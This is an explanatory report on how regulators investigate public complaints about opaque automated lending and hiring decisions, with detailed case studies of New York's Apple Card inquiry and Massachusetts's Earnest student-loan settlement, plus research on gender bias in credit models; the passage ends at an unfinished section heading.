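# How regulators investigate opaque model decisions after public complaints

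## How does a complaint about an automated decision become an investigation?

Suppose software refuses a student's online application for a private loan before any employee has seen it, and the refusal letter gives a reason that is wrong or too vague to act on. The student cannot tell whether the problem was income, a typing error, the choice of college or something the lender should not have considered. The attorney general of Massachusetts alleged similar practices against a student-loan company that settled for $2.5 million in July 2025. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, lists the allegations, including that the company automatically rejected applicants without a green card, without considering whether they could repay, and that its refusal notices gave inaccurate and non-specific reasons.

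An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or largely, such as a credit limit, a denied insurance claim or a rejected job application. An opaque model is one whose reasons the affected person, the regulator or even the firm running it cannot readily see. Some models are opaque because they are kept secret, or because the vendor that built them will not describe them to its customers. Others combine so many inputs that nobody can explain in a sentence why one applicant failed. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warned that AI hiring tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

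An applicant can learn little about a model from one refusal, because they have no other outcomes to compare it with. An investigation helps mainly because the regulator can demand the records of everyone who applied.

Investigators may be looking for deception, careless design or faulty refusal notices, but they usually suspect discrimination, for which US law has two theories. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A firm can do this openly or through a proxy, an input that stands in for the trait, as a postcode can for race. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the firm's motive. In a disparate impact claim, as Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) describe in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*,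 the accuser uses statistics to show that the practice disproportionately harms one group. The firm may answer that the practice is a business necessity, but this defence fails if the accuser can point to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or rule that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

In the Massachusetts case, the evidence an investigator would want depends on the legal theory. The lender's model used the cohort default rate, a federal statistic on how often a college's former students default on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this input lowered approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants. To prove disparate treatment, an investigator would want emails and design notes showing that someone chose the input because of race. Disparate impact doesn't require intent, so the investigator would instead want the application files,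 the approval rates and a test of how the model behaves without the input.

### What sets an investigation off

Complaints reach regulators by five main routes: a viral post, a news investigation, a research paper, an advocacy group's filing or an individual's filing. In the best-known viral case, customers' public complaints about the Apple Card's credit limits for women led New York's financial regulator to investigate.

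News reports take longer to have an effect and often influence legislators first. In 2023, Ross and Herman reported on software that cut short elderly patients' rehabilitation care. According to Chien and colleagues, this was one of several exposés that helped motivate new state and city laws on algorithms. Research can provide statistics for a case. In November 2022, the National Credit Union Administration, the federal regulator of credit unions, published a study of racial gaps in mortgage lending, which was possible because US law requires mortgage lenders to report their lending data. Applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union the next year cited the study in their complaint.

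Advocacy groups formally ask agencies to investigate products. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, to act against HireVue's video-interview assessments. In 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar request about Aon's hiring tests. The FTC does not have to open a case in response to such a request. Individual complaints are the usual route, and most of them never become public.

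Few cases begin with viral complaints. Chien and colleagues found 15 US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination, including private lawsuits, and the main text of their paper lists 13. Of those 13, only the Apple Card case appears to have begun with widely shared posts. A government agency was the complainant in only four, and applicants, policyholders, prisoners or campaign groups brought the other nine.

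The 15 cases are also not a random sample, as their compilers acknowledge. They searched two legal databases, sifted 88 overlapping results and then added web searches. Each agency has its own tracking system and publication rules, and many state filings never reach a searchable archive. An investigation that an agency quietly drops may leave no public record. People who do not know that software decided their case also cannot complain about the software. The share of known cases that ended in a settlement therefore does not show how often complaints in general have merit.

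### The usual stages

Most investigations follow similar steps, although no single statute sets the order. Investigators often return to earlier steps when an answer raises a new question.

The agency usually makes first contact by letter, describing the complaint and asking which product and decisions are involved, who built the model, and what part employees play. The EEOC's equivalent is a notice that tells the employer a worker has filed a charge, the commission's term for a formal complaint, and invites the employer to state its position.

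The regulator then, or at the same time, issues a preservation order, which tells the firm to keep records that the investigation may need. This matters more for models than for paper files because a firm may retrain a model every few months, and once it has deleted the old version, nobody can run the refused application through it again. With an early order, investigators don't have to reconstruct past model versions from code fragments and deployment logs, which Chien and colleagues list among the tasks for which investigators still lack good methods.

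The document demand covers lending or hiring policies, the model's technical documentation, test results, vendor contracts, earlier complaints, and staff messages about which inputs to use. The separate data request is harder to meet. Investigators want a row for every applicant, with the inputs, score, outcome, date and model version, but the records often lack what they most need, each applicant's race. Credit law generally bars lenders from asking for it, and insurers may not record it either. When policyholders settled a case against the insurer Allstate in 2007 over allegedly discriminatory premiums, the company had no record of its customers' race, so nobody could notify the people the case concerned. Investigators have since learned to estimate race from surnames and addresses, though the practice has critics.

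Investigators interview engineers, product managers and the staff who handle exceptions, sometimes under oath, to learn what the files leave out. In Massachusetts, the attorney general alleged that the lender's underwriters could override the model's decisions without proper controls, which investigators could not have learned from a copy of the model alone.

Investigators then analyze the material and commonly request more. Chien and colleagues report that firms often hand over incomplete or inconsistent material, some because they kept poor records and some as a strategy. It is hard for an outsider to tell which, and an investigator may have to spend months establishing that a missing file never existed.

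The case then ends in closure, settlement or a lawsuit. New York's regulator closed the Apple Card case after finding no unlawful discrimination. A settlement can change a product substantially even when the fine is small. In June 2022 Meta settled with the Justice Department over the software that chose which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and to build a system to reduce differences by sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid ended with a five-year ban on using facial recognition. The chain's system for spotting suspected shoplifters had produced more than 900 alerts in five days from a single stored image.

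### Who can compel what

A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents, data or testimony. The FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending, call theirs civil investigative demands, and both can issue them before filing a suit. If a firm refuses, the agency has to ask a federal court to order compliance. As a result, much of an investigation consists of lawyers negotiating scope and deadlines. The CFPB also supervises large banks and some other lenders, and its examiners can inspect those firms' files without opening an enforcement case.

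The EEOC can subpoena evidence relevant to a charge. For most purposes it needs a charge before it can investigate, although one of its own commissioners may file one. A worker's complaint to the EEOC therefore has a legal weight that a consumer's report to the FTC lacks, since FTC staff may or may not use the report.

State attorneys general use consumer-protection and civil-rights statutes. Their subpoena powers vary by state but cover almost any type of business. State financial and insurance regulators oversee fewer types of business but have more power over them, because they license the firms and can examine their books as a condition of the licence. Insurance regulators can also conduct market conduct examinations, which are inspections of how an insurer treats its customers. An insurer that obstructs one risks losing its right to sell policies.

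Licensing has a weak point because many lenders and insurers rent their models from outside vendors that hold no licence. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Financial Services* (Stapleton and Bomberger, 2026) notes a federal example. In May 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the credit-union regulator had no authority to examine credit unions' technology suppliers, and recommended that Congress consider granting it.

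European data protection authorities have power over the use of personal data, whatever the industry and whether or not anyone alleges discrimination. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone may complain to the authority, which must look into the complaint to an appropriate extent and report back. The authority can audit a company, enter its premises, order it to hand over any information the authority needs, and limit or ban its processing of the data. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No US agency has a general power of this kind over automated decisions.

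### Which US powers are in use in late 2026

Federal agencies still have their subpoenas. What has changed since April 2025 is the kind of wrong for which they will use them.

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order against disparate-impact liability. He told every agency to "deprioritize" enforcing any statute or regulation to the extent that it includes such liability. The attorney general, the EEOC's chair and the heads of the consumer and housing agencies had 45 days to review pending matters that relied on the theory. All agencies had 90 days to revisit court orders and consent judgments already in force. Disparate impact has been in the text of Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, since 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute by order. Agencies nonetheless stopped spending staff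 time on the theory.

The EEOC moved first. In a memo of September 15, 2025, its leadership told staff to close pending charges that rested solely on disparate impact by the end of that month. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) also reports that the memo allowed limited exceptions and that staff were to send the workers "right to sue" letters by October 31. A worker then has 90 days to file a lawsuit. The letter is a poor substitute for an investigation because, without the commission's subpoena, the worker has to pay for a lawsuit and get it past the employer's first motions to dismiss before seeing any of the employer's data.

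Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver, challenged the policy in court. The EEOC had told her in December 2024 that it was "very interested" in her case, according to The Nation (2025), but closed it the following September for reasons unrelated to its merits. She sued in October, arguing that the law entitled her to an investigation and an attempt at conciliation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*. A federal judge dismissed the suit on November 25. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker’s Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the judge held she had not shown an injury that gave her standing to sue. The ruling did not decide whether the closures were lawful, and it suggests that the people best placed to object may struggle to get a court to hear them.

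The commission has also lost some of its ability to do this work. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the commission eliminated the posts of many in-house statisticians and labor economists, who would analyze a hiring model's results, and withdrew its 2022 guidance on AI tools and disability. A later administration could rescind the memo in a day, but rebuilding the staff would take longer.

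In June 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The department said an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. Under its reading, the person complaining must show that one specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and offer an alternative that works equally well for the employer. If the model is opaque, an outsider could hardly do either without the records an investigation would have obtained. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal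 has gone to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree found that final action on part of the guidelines was projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027.

In lending, the change came through a final rule that the CFPB issued on April 22, 2026. The rule removed the "effects test", credit law's version of disparate impact, from Regulation B, the rulebook for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the rule's summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). In the spring, the bureau had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

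A May 1 rule dropped pricing and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. The Navy Federal suit used public mortgage data, but small-business borrowers will now have less public data to support a similar suit.

Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed one on October 29, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360 reported it as the second suit in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

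The FTC went furthest. In its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, it renounced disparate-impact claims in every context and discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which gives the agency broad power over unfair and deceptive practices. It also announced agreements easing the obligations of two car-dealer groups and one individual under past settlements. The agency might still be able to bring a case like Rite Aid's, since false accusations of shoplifting injure customers of any race, but it would have to argue the case without relying on the racial pattern.

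A month earlier, the FTC had proposed a policy that would treat "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI outputs as deceptive. The advocacy group Free Press argues in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the policy would also threaten models that correct for bias. If so, a firm could face a greater risk of federal action for fixing a gap between groups than for leaving it alone.

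Current and former FTC commissioners disagree about what an unexplained racial gap in results proves. The current commissioners hold that the gap may reflect conditions outside the firm, that guessing race from surnames and addresses produces high error rates, and that the only dependable way for a business to avoid liability for such gaps is to balance its results by race. They also say courts have long experience detecting when a neutral rule hides a bad motive. When Rohit Chopra was an FTC commissioner, he argued that investigators need to look at effects because direct evidence of racist intent is hard to uncover.

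Chopra's argument is stronger for opaque models. A model trained on past decisions has no motives, and its builders may not have meant to discriminate, so a search for intent can find nothing while the harm continues. Trump's order also overstates the disparate-impact doctrine when it describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of guilt wherever outcomes differ. New York's regulator, for example, looked for disparate impact in the Apple Card and cleared the bank. The FTC's best reply is that the business-necessity defense often gives little protection in practice, and that cautious firms change their behavior long before anyone tests the defense in court.

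Federal investigators are still active. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, plus at least a dozen actions to enforce subpoenas. The FTC says it will keep bringing disparate-treatment cases under the credit law. Lenders must still send refusal notices. Applicants with evidence of intent or a false notice can still interest a federal agency, but those who can show only that a model rejects one group more often now have to turn to a private lawyer or a state.

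States differ in what they can offer. Massachusetts settled its student-loan case on a disparate-impact theory less than three months after Trump's order. New Jersey's civil-rights officials said in January 2025 that the state's discrimination law covers algorithms, and the state has since adopted a disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court in September 2026 to strike down that rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Under Texas's 2025 AI law, by contrast, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent to discriminate, as Stapleton and Bomberger explain. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and a year later its legislators postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026.

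The federal government has also tried to limit what states can do. Trump's April 2025 order asked the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules. A proposed pause on enforcing state and local AI laws failed in the Senate that July. The FTC's commissioners noted that their August statement does not pre-empt state or local law. Chopra, who later ran the CFPB, now heads California's consumer-services agency. He told a conference in November 2026 that states cannot simply rely on federal regulators, and that his agency was already considering lawsuits against AI companies that ignore state rules (Schroeder, 2026, *California Consumer Watchdog Chief Says AI Companies That Violate State Rules Will...*).

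## What did New York's regulator demand and find in the Apple Card case?

The New York State Department of Financial Services could investigate the Apple Card without waiting for a federal agency. The card's lender, Goldman Sachs Bank USA, holds a New York charter, and the department enforces both federal and state law against credit discrimination. It opened its inquiry in November 2019 and finished sixteen months later. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from the department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

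### From the launch to the inquiry

Apple and Goldman launched the card on August 20, 2019. The advertisements described it as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman wrote the credit policy, decided who got a card, set credit limits, and ran customer service. People applied on their iPhones and could start spending within minutes. Millions of Americans applied in the first few months, including hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers.

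On November 7, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson began posting on Twitter that his Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where income earned during a marriage generally belongs to both spouses. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets.

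Jamie Heinemeier Hansson gave her side four days later in *About the Apple Card* (Heinemeier Hansson, 2019). She wrote that she had used credit in the United States for far longer than her husband, had never paid late and had the higher credit score. When she asked about her limit, staff told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score." A manager who knew about the tweets then told her that her limit would go up to match her husband's, again without any real explanation. She took this as proof that rich people nearly always get their way.

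Goldman reviewed both couples' files and raised both women's limits within days. It also dropped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before requesting a higher limit. Neither step shows that the original limits were wrong, since a bank facing a public scandal has reason to be generous whether or not its files justify it.

By Saturday, November 9, the department had announced an investigation. It used Twitter to ask people who had suffered discrimination to email, and it invited technical experts to get in touch, PaymentsJournal reported. Linda Lacewell, the department's head, objected to Goldman's staff blaming the software. "There's no such person called 'The Algorithm'," she said, according to The Financial Brand. She added that a procedure with a disparate impact needed correcting, whatever the bank had intended.

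Goldman answered that it could not have discriminated because it did not know applicants' sex or marital status. Carey Halio, the bank's chief executive, said that many people with surprisingly low limits held only supplementary cards on a spouse's account and so had little credit history of their own. *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits* (Wieczner and Morris, 2019) reported her statement and a small experiment in which Wieczner, who had a $20,000 limit, asked her husband to apply. He got $7,500, although their credit scores were almost identical and neither had any debt.

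Any one couple's experience proves little. People tend to post about credit limits that shock them, so many complaints from wives could have come from a biased model or from a neutral one that gave many spouses very different limits. To tell which, the department needed the records of applicants who had never complained.

### What the investigators obtained

The department collected several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman and Apple, met representatives of both companies, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. The department does not mention a subpoena, and as the bank's supervisor it may not have needed one.

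The most valuable item was the underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period of about eleven weeks from the card's launch to the first complaints. Ending there was sensible because Goldman changed how it handled appeals once the posts spread, so later records would have mixed the old and new practices. A unit that regularly checks state-chartered banks for lending discrimination analyzed the data by regression, a statistical method that can estimate how far outcomes differ between men and women who are otherwise alike. The unit had recently found faults at other lenders, including staff with too much discretion over loan applications.

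The couple whose complaint started the case were probably not in this file, because the department described them as living in a community property state, and New York is not one.

The investigators also reviewed Goldman's internal controls and found that the bank had a program to make sure its lending policy and statistical model did not use prohibited characteristics or produce disparate impacts. Finally, they asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department of discrimination.

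### What Goldman could explain, and to whom

Goldman could identify the factors behind each of those decisions, including the applicant's credit score, income, existing debt, missed payments and share of available credit already in use. The decisions appeared to follow the bank's credit policy, and the department found none of the factors unlawful. The bank could apparently explain decisions that were opaque to customers. The department published no example of these explanations, so it is unclear whether Goldman showed how much each factor affected a credit limit or only which factors it used.

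Many complainants believed that spouses who share their finances should get the same terms, but the spouses' credit files usually differed more than they realized. Often only one spouse had signed the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders treat a longer and more varied repayment record as a sign that someone will repay, so spouses can get different credit limits even when they keep all their money in one account.

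Apple Card's rules made differences between spouses' credit limits easier to see. Many couples share a credit card by making one spouse an authorized user, who can spend on the account without a credit check. Apple Card did not allow this, so each spouse had to apply separately and got their own limit.

Customers who asked were told none of this. *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019), a RAND commentary, treated the Hanssons' inability to get a clear reason from anyone as more troubling than the limits themselves. The department explained that the law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for the amount or terms of credit they granted. Goldman therefore had no legal duty to explain a very low limit, and customers who received one had to rely on whatever customer service chose to say.

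The department criticized Goldman for this even though it was lawful. It thought the bank seemed unprepared for the possibility that a complex model's near-instant decisions would surprise people, and that pressure to launch by a particular date had made the problem worse. A quicker way to appeal would have made customers feel more fairly treated.

### The outcome

The department found no unlawful discrimination. On disparate treatment, it found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that Goldman had intentionally judged women and men by different standards. On disparate impact, it reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It did find deficiencies in customer service and transparency, but imposed no fine for them.

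Goldman had already dropped the six-month wait. During the investigation, after discussions with the department, the two companies began to explain on the card's website which data the bank used and how applicants could improve their chances. In June 2020 they introduced Path to Apple Card, which gives some rejected applicants a list of steps, such as paying on time and reducing card debt, and promises approval to those who complete them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and Goldman had approved nearly 5,000 of them, about 7%. The department expected nearly a third of participants to qualify within weeks.

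Path to Apple Card was the largest change, but it did not help someone like Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, who already had a card and wanted to know why her limit was so low. The new appeals policy and the website came closer to addressing her complaint. The department never published the reasons for the 20-fold difference in credit limits that prompted the case.

Federal regulators later penalized both companies over the card on separate grounds. On October 23, 2024, the CFPB ordered Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and $19.8 million to customers, according to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*. Apple had to pay $25 million. Apple had failed to send Goldman some customers' disputes over charges, and Goldman had failed to investigate others reasonably, in some cases holding people responsible for charges they said they had never authorized. The CFPB also found that the companies had misled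 customers about interest-free payment plans for Apple devices. Neither order dealt with credit limits or sex discrimination.

The orders give details of the pressure to launch, which New York had described only in general terms. Goldman's board heard on August 16, 2019 that the system for handling disputes was "not fully ready", and the card went on sale four days later. The contract allowed Apple to charge Goldman $25 million for every 90 days of delay the bank caused, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Orders Apple, Goldman Sachs to Pay $90 Million*. Apple said it strongly disagreed with the bureau's account of its conduct.

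The CFPB ended its order against Apple on September 22, 2025, and waived any alleged breaches of it, according to the bureau's *Apple Inc*. Apple had already paid the penalty but avoided most of the five years of monitoring it had agreed to, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* (2025). Goldman's order was still active the next day, and as of July 2026 the bureau had not posted a termination. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave* reports that by November 2026 JPMorgan Chase was preparing to replace Goldman as the card's issuer.

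### How much the regression could have found

Some people never accepted New York's conclusion. *Incident 92* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still states as fact that the card's rates and limits showed gender bias. The regulator had far better evidence than the catalogue's editors, who relied on press reports, but it published too little of its analysis for outsiders to check.

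The department did not publish an estimate of the gap in outcomes between men and women, a margin of error or a list of the characteristics it held constant. With nearly 400,000 applicants, a regression can detect small differences, so "similar" outcomes might mean that the analysts found no measurable gap, or that they found one and thought it too small to matter. Publishing the size of the gap would have revealed very little about Goldman's model, though the department may have had good reason to keep the model's details private.

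The department also did not explain how it knew which applicants were women, given that Goldman said it did not know. Analysts who lack this information commonly infer sex from first names. Random errors in those guesses make a gap look smaller than it is. If the groups are of equal size and the analyst mislabels 5% of each, a true gap of $1,000 will show up as about $900, so errors at that rate would not have hidden a large disparity.

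The missing list of characteristics is a bigger problem. If a model sets each limit using only the applicant's score, income, debts and payment history, two applicants who match on all of these must get the same limit whatever their sex. An audit that fully adjusts for these inputs will correctly find that sex has no effect of its own, even if the model systematically misjudges how likely women are to repay. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about audits of lending models in general.

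Such a regression can still expose a bank that secretly considers applicants' sex, or employees who override the model to women's disadvantage. If New York's analysts held only a few characteristics constant, their test could also have revealed a gap caused by any input they left out that disadvantaged women. The department's phrase "equivalent credit characteristics" does not show how many they held constant.

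Credit history is one example of why the choice matters. According to Halio, many low limits went to people who had relied on a spouse's cards. Wieczner and Morris pointed out that this could unintentionally disadvantage married women. Analysts who hold credit history constant compare women with short histories to men with short histories, so they cannot detect a disadvantage that arises because more women have short histories.

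The department considered credit history a lawful basis for a decision and advised people to build their own. That is reasonable, since lenders use past repayment to predict future repayment. But the department describes no search for a less discriminatory alternative, which would have been the next step. It does describe an experiment in which Goldman, for some months, let applicants with little or no credit history submit their record of Apple purchases. The bank offered those it approved a limit of at most $2,500, and ended the experiment after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

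### What happens when a model cannot use sex

Goldman defended itself by saying it did not know applicants' sex. Several groups of researchers have since found that this lack of information can harm women. Stephanie Kelley and three co-authors tested the idea in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, using public data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. They simulated the same lender under three sets of rules: it could collect and use data on applicants' sex, as in Singapore; collect the data but not use it in individual decisions, as in Canada and the European Union; or do neither, as in the United States.

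*How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the team, explains the mechanism with an invented example. Suppose women repay more reliably than men with the same work experience, so a woman with three years' experience is as safe a borrower as a man with five. Women also tend to have less experience, and they make up only about a fifth of the past borrowers in the model's training data. A model that isn't given borrowers' sex estimates the same risk for everyone with three years' experience. Because most of the past borrowers were men, that estimate is close to the men's risk, and the lender rejects women who would have repaid.

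In the simulations, withholding sex from the model raised discrimination nearly 2.8 times and cut profits by about 0.25%. The researchers measured discrimination as the difference between men and women in how often the lender's approvals were correct, and readers can't tell from the multiple alone how large that difference was originally. Smith School of Business' *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022) also found that machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical ones under all three sets of rules, so returning to simpler scoring would not have removed the problem.

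New York's regulator compared outcomes, though the comparison had weaknesses. The INSEAD article therefore goes too far when it attributes the regulator's finding only to Goldman not having used gender data.

Coots and colleagues studied an American online lender that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They examined 79,251 loans from 2019, inferring borrowers' sex from first names, and compared the lender's returns on loans to men and women. If a lender prices risk accurately, those returns should be roughly the same, because the interest rate already accounts for any difference in risk. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, so women had paid too much for the risk they posed.

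The researchers checked other explanations for the gap. A cautious lender might demand higher returns from riskier customers, but here the men were the riskier group, and the lender had aimed for higher returns from them. The gap also remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. The lender would not share its risk scores, so the researchers built their own model from the same inputs, leaving out race and sex. This model slightly overestimated how often women would default.

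Adding race and sex to the model corrected the error. Approval rates rose by 1.5 percentage points for women and fell by half a point for men. For Black borrowers, whose risk the original model had underestimated, the correction would have lowered the approval rate by three points and raised the average interest rate by 0.8 points. A policymaker who wants lenders to consider applicants' sex because it helps women would have to decide whether to let them consider race too.

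Sean Higgins, an economist who studied lending in the Dominican Republic, favored changing the law. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) reported that his team trained one model on men and women together and another on women alone, and that 93% of the women got more credit from the second. Those results were preliminary, and they are weaker evidence about the effect of hiding sex from a model than they look, because the joint model could also use sex. The law professor Andrew Selbst warned in the same article that if lenders could include race and sex, some would use them to discriminate in ways that would be very hard to police.

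### The size of gap a complaint can reveal

None of these researchers had Goldman's data, and the two Federal Reserve economists who published the closest study of card limits, eight months after New York's report, didn't have it either. *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits* (Blascak and Tranfaglia, 2021) matched mortgage records, which state the borrower's sex, with credit-bureau files for 841,125 people who had taken out a mortgage alone. Between 2006 and 2016, the average total limit across all of a person's cards was $30,079 for men and $28,544 for women. After the economists allowed for income, credit score, age, race, place, number of cards and other factors, a gap of $1,323 remained, about 4.5% of the men's average.

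The gap between men's and women's credit limits was widest among people with the best credit scores, where it passed $4,000 by the end of 2017. Among people with the lowest scores, women sometimes had higher limits than men. Differences in men's and women's characteristics accounted for only about a tenth of the overall gap. Most of it arose because women had lower limits than men with the same characteristics.

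Blascak and Tranfaglia make no claim about the cause. Total credit limits build up over years as people apply for cards or ignore offers, and the economists think differences in income and demand for credit are the most likely explanation. They consider unequal treatment unlikely, partly because software now makes most card decisions, which they think limits bias. Coots and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since automation can remove a loan officer's prejudice but still rely on a model that estimates women's risk inaccurately. Blascak and Tranfaglia's study can't contradict New York's finding about the Apple Card, because its data end before the card existed and cover only people with mortgages.

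On a $10,000 limit, a 4.5% gap is $450. A couple comparing their limits would be unlikely to see that as evidence of sexism or post about it. The 20-fold gap that went viral is so far outside the range of these studies that it almost certainly had another cause, such as a difference between the two credit files. The complaint that set off the investigation was therefore a poor guide to the kind of bias most likely to exist.

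New York's department had enough data to look for a smaller gap, and its conclusion is plausible under the law at the time. It could not have told Goldman to add sex to the model, because lenders may not consider sex. The department wrote that lawful inputs such as income and credit history can carry past discrimination into present scores and that the laws against lending discrimination need to be strengthened and modernized, and it did not present the card as proof that lending is fair.

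The department could have gone further by examining repayment records. In November 2019 the oldest Apple Card accounts were less than three months old, too new to show who would default. By March 2021 Goldman had more than a year of payments from its first customers, enough for at least an early check on whether women had repaid better than men with the same limits and interest rates. The department mentions no such check. Coots and colleagues say regulators could run a similar test on other online lenders, because interest rates and defaults for each loan are typically easy to obtain.

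## What have investigators found in other lenders' models?

New York published very little about how Goldman's model worked, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office described Earnest Operations' underwriting stage by stage in a July 2025 settlement. The student-loan company agreed to pay $2.5 million. The settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, was filed in court in place of a lawsuit, and its allegations never went before a judge. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law, and said it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation.

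It is not clear what prompted the inquiry. In February 2020, five Democratic senators questioned Earnest and five other companies about their use of educational data, but neither the settlement nor the office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), mentions the senators or a complaint.

### How Earnest decided

Earnest refinanced student loans from 2015, made new student loans from 2019 and offered personal loans until 2020. Its automated process generally had three stages. In the first two, "prescreen decline" and "quick decline", knockout rules rejected anyone who missed a set threshold. In the third, a model produced a risk score, which led to a recommendation on whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

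Under one knockout rule, Earnest automatically rejected noncitizens without a green card before they had submitted a full application. The rule lasted until June 30, 2023, and the attorney general alleged that it created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Earnest had disclosed the requirement in March 2020, when it told the senators that refinancing customers had to be citizens or eligible permanent residents. The senators' review, published by the Office of Senator Warren as *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, criticized lenders for considering applicants' colleges and majors but did not discuss this rule.

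Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard. Employees picked the inputs and gave each a weight they thought would help predict default. One input was the cohort default rate of the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that using this rate harmed Black and Hispanic applicants' approval rates and loan terms. Earnest stopped using it in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement. The attorney general's office did not publish the size of the gap, so outsiders cannot judge how much the input mattered.

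The staff overrides continued until 2018. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but in practice underwriters changed decisions and prices on their own. A five-page appendix listed factors for them to consider but didn't explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, give an applicant at a top law firm a lower rate than the applicant's score warranted. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. The attorney general alleged that some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

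Earnest allegedly designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. The model may therefore have preserved the habits of the underwriters who made those decisions, including any prejudices, even after they no longer had discretion.

According to the attorney general, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or a sample of its underwriters' decisions for discrimination. Earnest required written certification that each new underwriting criterion met its fair-lending policy, but its compliance officer never received any. In 2020 Earnest had told the senators that its compliance team used "transactional testing" to look for discrimination, including in decisions that involved human judgment. The allegation is undated, so the two accounts may describe different years. Unlike the senators, who had to rely on the company's letter,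 the attorney general could demand the test records.

Earnest's refusal notices could give applicants the wrong reasons. Employees who rejected an applicant chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu omitted educational inputs that the models used. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another. Earnest also deployed a model that generated reasons automatically. When this model failed to give a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the software had refused the application without being able to see how it reached its decision.

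### What Earnest agreed to change

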